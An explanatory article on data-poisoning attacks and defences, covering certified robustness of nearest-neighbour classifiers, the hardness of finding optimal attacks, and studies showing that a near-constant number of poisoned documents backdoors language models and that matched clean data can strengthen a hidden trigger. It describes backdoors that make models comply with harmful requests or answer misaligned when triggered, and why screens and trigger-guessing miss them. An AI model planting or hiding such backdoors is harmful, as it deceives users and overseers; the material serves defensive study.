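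The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data.
- The filter doesn't remove clean points that matter much to the model.
- The loss is convex, which excludes training a whole neural network but allows a linear classifier on top of fixed features, as in the test with dogs and fish.
- The attacker can't influence the filter.

The last assumption fails when the defender computes the class centres from the poisoned data. With centres computed this way, the error on the digits reached 40%, and 30 attack points per 100 clean ones raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 22%. An ordinary nearest-neighbour filter also violates the assumption, but the version by Paudice and colleagues measures distances only to trusted points, so the same kind of limit could in principle apply to it.

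Computing the limit requires clean data, which a defender under attack presumably doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the limit to compare filters during design, and don't offer it as a guarantee for a deployed model.

### Counting how many votes an attacker can change

A nearest-neighbour classifier has a guarantee that is much easier to compute. Suppose it labels an email by a vote among the 11 closest training points, of which nine are spam and two are ordinary mail. An attacker inserts a point labelled "ordinary" very close to the email. The new point joins the vote and pushes out the farthest of the 11. In the worst case for the defender, that point was spam, so spam loses a vote and ordinary mail gains one.

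| Attack points inserted | Spam votes | Ordinary votes | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | Spam |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | Spam |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | Spam |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Spam |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Ordinary |

Three insertions can't change the prediction wherever the attacker puts them, but four might. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove the general rule. If the leading label has *s*ₐ votes and the runner-up has *s*_b, the prediction is safe against

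$$\Big\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \Big\rceil - 1$$

attack points, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example this is ⌈3.5⌉ − 1 = 3. If the classifier resolves ties in favour of the leading label, one is added to the difference before halving. The rule also covers an attacker who alters or deletes training points, since each such change can shift at most one vote from the leader to the runner-up.

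The number of neighbours limits the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote among 11 neighbours is safe against only five attack points, while a unanimous vote among 5,000 is safe against about 2,500. But a large neighbourhood includes points that have little to do with the input, so the classifier makes more mistakes even when there is no attack. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, using fewer neighbours gave higher accuracy on clean data, but the guaranteed accuracy fell faster as the number of attack points grew.

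Certified accuracy measures protection as the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly after any attack within the budget. If it labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly but only 60 of those have a large enough lead to withstand three attack points, its certified accuracy at three is at least 60%. On CIFAR-10 with 500 attack points, using features from CLIP instead of simple hand-designed ones improved certified accuracy by 43.0%. This result assumes that the attacker hasn't poisoned CLIP itself.

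Considering several inputs together can strengthen the guarantee, as Jia and colleagues show for a classifier that takes a vote among all training points within a fixed radius of the input. Suppose two inputs have different predicted labels, each with a lead of five votes, and the attacker can alter three training points. Even after adding three votes for the runner-up, the attacker must remove at least two from the leader to overturn either prediction. Overturning both would require removing at least four, because no training point votes for both leading labels. The attacker can remove only three, so at least one prediction will stand. Checking each input separately would certify neither prediction. On handwritten digits with 1,000 attack points, the joint calculation improved certified accuracy by 15.1%.

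The guarantee applies only to predictions made by the vote itself. It doesn't extend to a neural network trained on data filtered by neighbour votes, because a few attack points missed by the filter may strongly affect the network.

### Why a hard problem is no protection

Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023) proved in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* that finding the best attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier with *k* = 1 is NP-hard, even when the attacker inserts only one point. The attacker wants to change the predictions for a list of target inputs. An inserted point changes a target's label if it lies closer to the target than any existing training point. Each target therefore has a ball around it, and the attacker wants a position inside as many balls as possible.

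This means no known method finds the best position quickly in every case. A method could still find a good position quickly in most cases, and an attacker rarely needs the best one. Vartanian and colleagues tested an approximate search on handwritten digits (10,000 training points) and motion-sensor recordings (6,000 training points). In both tests, ten attack points, or 0.1% of the training data for the digits, were enough to control the predictions for more than half of 50 targets.

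Their method chooses one point at a time. For *k* = 1, it also has a guarantee: if it finds the best position at each step, the resulting attack is at least 63% as good as the best possible one. This guarantee weakens as *k* grows.

The attacker's calculation is also easier in fewer dimensions. With two or three features, an older algorithm can find the best position exactly in a reasonable time. Reducing the number of features may still help the defender, because the balls overlap less. In small synthetic tests, the best single attack point controlled about 27% of the targets in two dimensions and all of them in 32. Reducing the digits from 784 features to 32 lowered the attacker's success by 12% to 26%, depending on the number of attack points, and raised the classifier's ordinary error only from 10.2% to 10.3%. On the sensor data, the attacker's success fell by 8% to 11%, but the error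 rose from 8.7% to 11.1%.

A similar result holds for label flipping. In *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues give an attack that is provably close to the best possible. On 10,000 points, for example, the attacker can set the method to find flips that cause, on average, at most 100 fewer mistakes than the best set. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of points, so a large training set is no obstacle in itself. But it grows extremely fast with the number of features and neighbours, which makes the method impractical for most real data.

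Hardness and certificates therefore offer very different protection. An attacker who makes three insertions into the 9–2 vote cannot change the prediction, however much computing power they have. With four insertions, the defender would be relying on the attacker failing to find the right place for them, and that place is easy to find in this case.

### Language models: counting documents instead of percentages

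Designers of filters usually express the threat as a poison rate, but for large language models the number of attack points may matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some models of each size were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so among these the larger models saw far more clean text. The attack was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

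The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The next table is based on the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. Its last column shows how many poisoned documents would get through if a defender could keep poison below 0.001% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents within a 0.001% limit |
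|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The limit that would probably protect the smallest model would let through six times as many documents as the attacker needs to attack the largest. A limit that is safe for a small test model can therefore be unsafe for the model a company deploys.

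The result also means that the recall a filter needs depends on how many documents the attacker plants. Suppose a filter must leave no more than 100 poisoned documents. If the attacker plants 250, the filter has to catch 60% of them. If the attacker plants 5,000, which is still only about 0.003% of the largest model's training text, the filter has to catch 98%, since a recall of 95% would leave 250.

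Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model behaved normally when the prompt had no trigger, and also when it had a phrase similar to the trigger. A tester who looks for backdoors by trying likely phrases could therefore try one very close to the trigger and notice nothing.

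The figure of 250 examples applies to one simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviour may take more. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The study didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training, or try to filter the data.

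### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Screening the content of each example has limits too. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. An example's effect can also depend on the clean data around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that some poisoned examples did little on their own but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

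In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after being trained on these lists alone. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

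The effect also appeared in three other settings. In the first, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names, which can lead a model to write as if it were the 19th century. In the second, they were answers that cheated on a task, paired with a prompt asking the model to cheat. In the third, which used a small image classifier, they were wrongly labelled digits with a white patch.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With matching clean data |
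|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The increase in misaligned answers is the smallest, and the untrained model already gave them 4.3% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data removes an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without any sign of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

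$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a share of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples. The formula doesn't explain every result, since enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

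This is worse for a threshold based on the poison rate than the finding about 250 documents, because extra clean data made the attack stronger instead of making little difference. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned. A tester should therefore vary the poison rate in two separate ways, by changing the number of attack points and by changing the amount of clean data.

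The kind of clean data matters too. In the experiment with number lists, the model gave no German answers when general instructions replaced the clean lists. Using both kinds of clean data weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. Clean data that closely resembles the poisoned examples may therefore be the worst choice for diluting an attack.

Checking examples one at a time would probably miss this attack, because no single list of numbers looks wrong. A neighbour test compares examples, but it detects conflicting labels or unusual distances, and these lists may have neither. Training a trial model on the suspicious batch alone would also miss the attack, since the batch has almost no effect without the clean data. The defender has to test the mixture that the final model will train on.

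Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and one small image classifier, and built the attacks themselves. The backdoor in the number lists required a feature that only the poisoned examples had. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared. They therefore suggest removing or standardising templates, tags and other marks of a source before combining data from several sources, but they haven't tested this as a defence.
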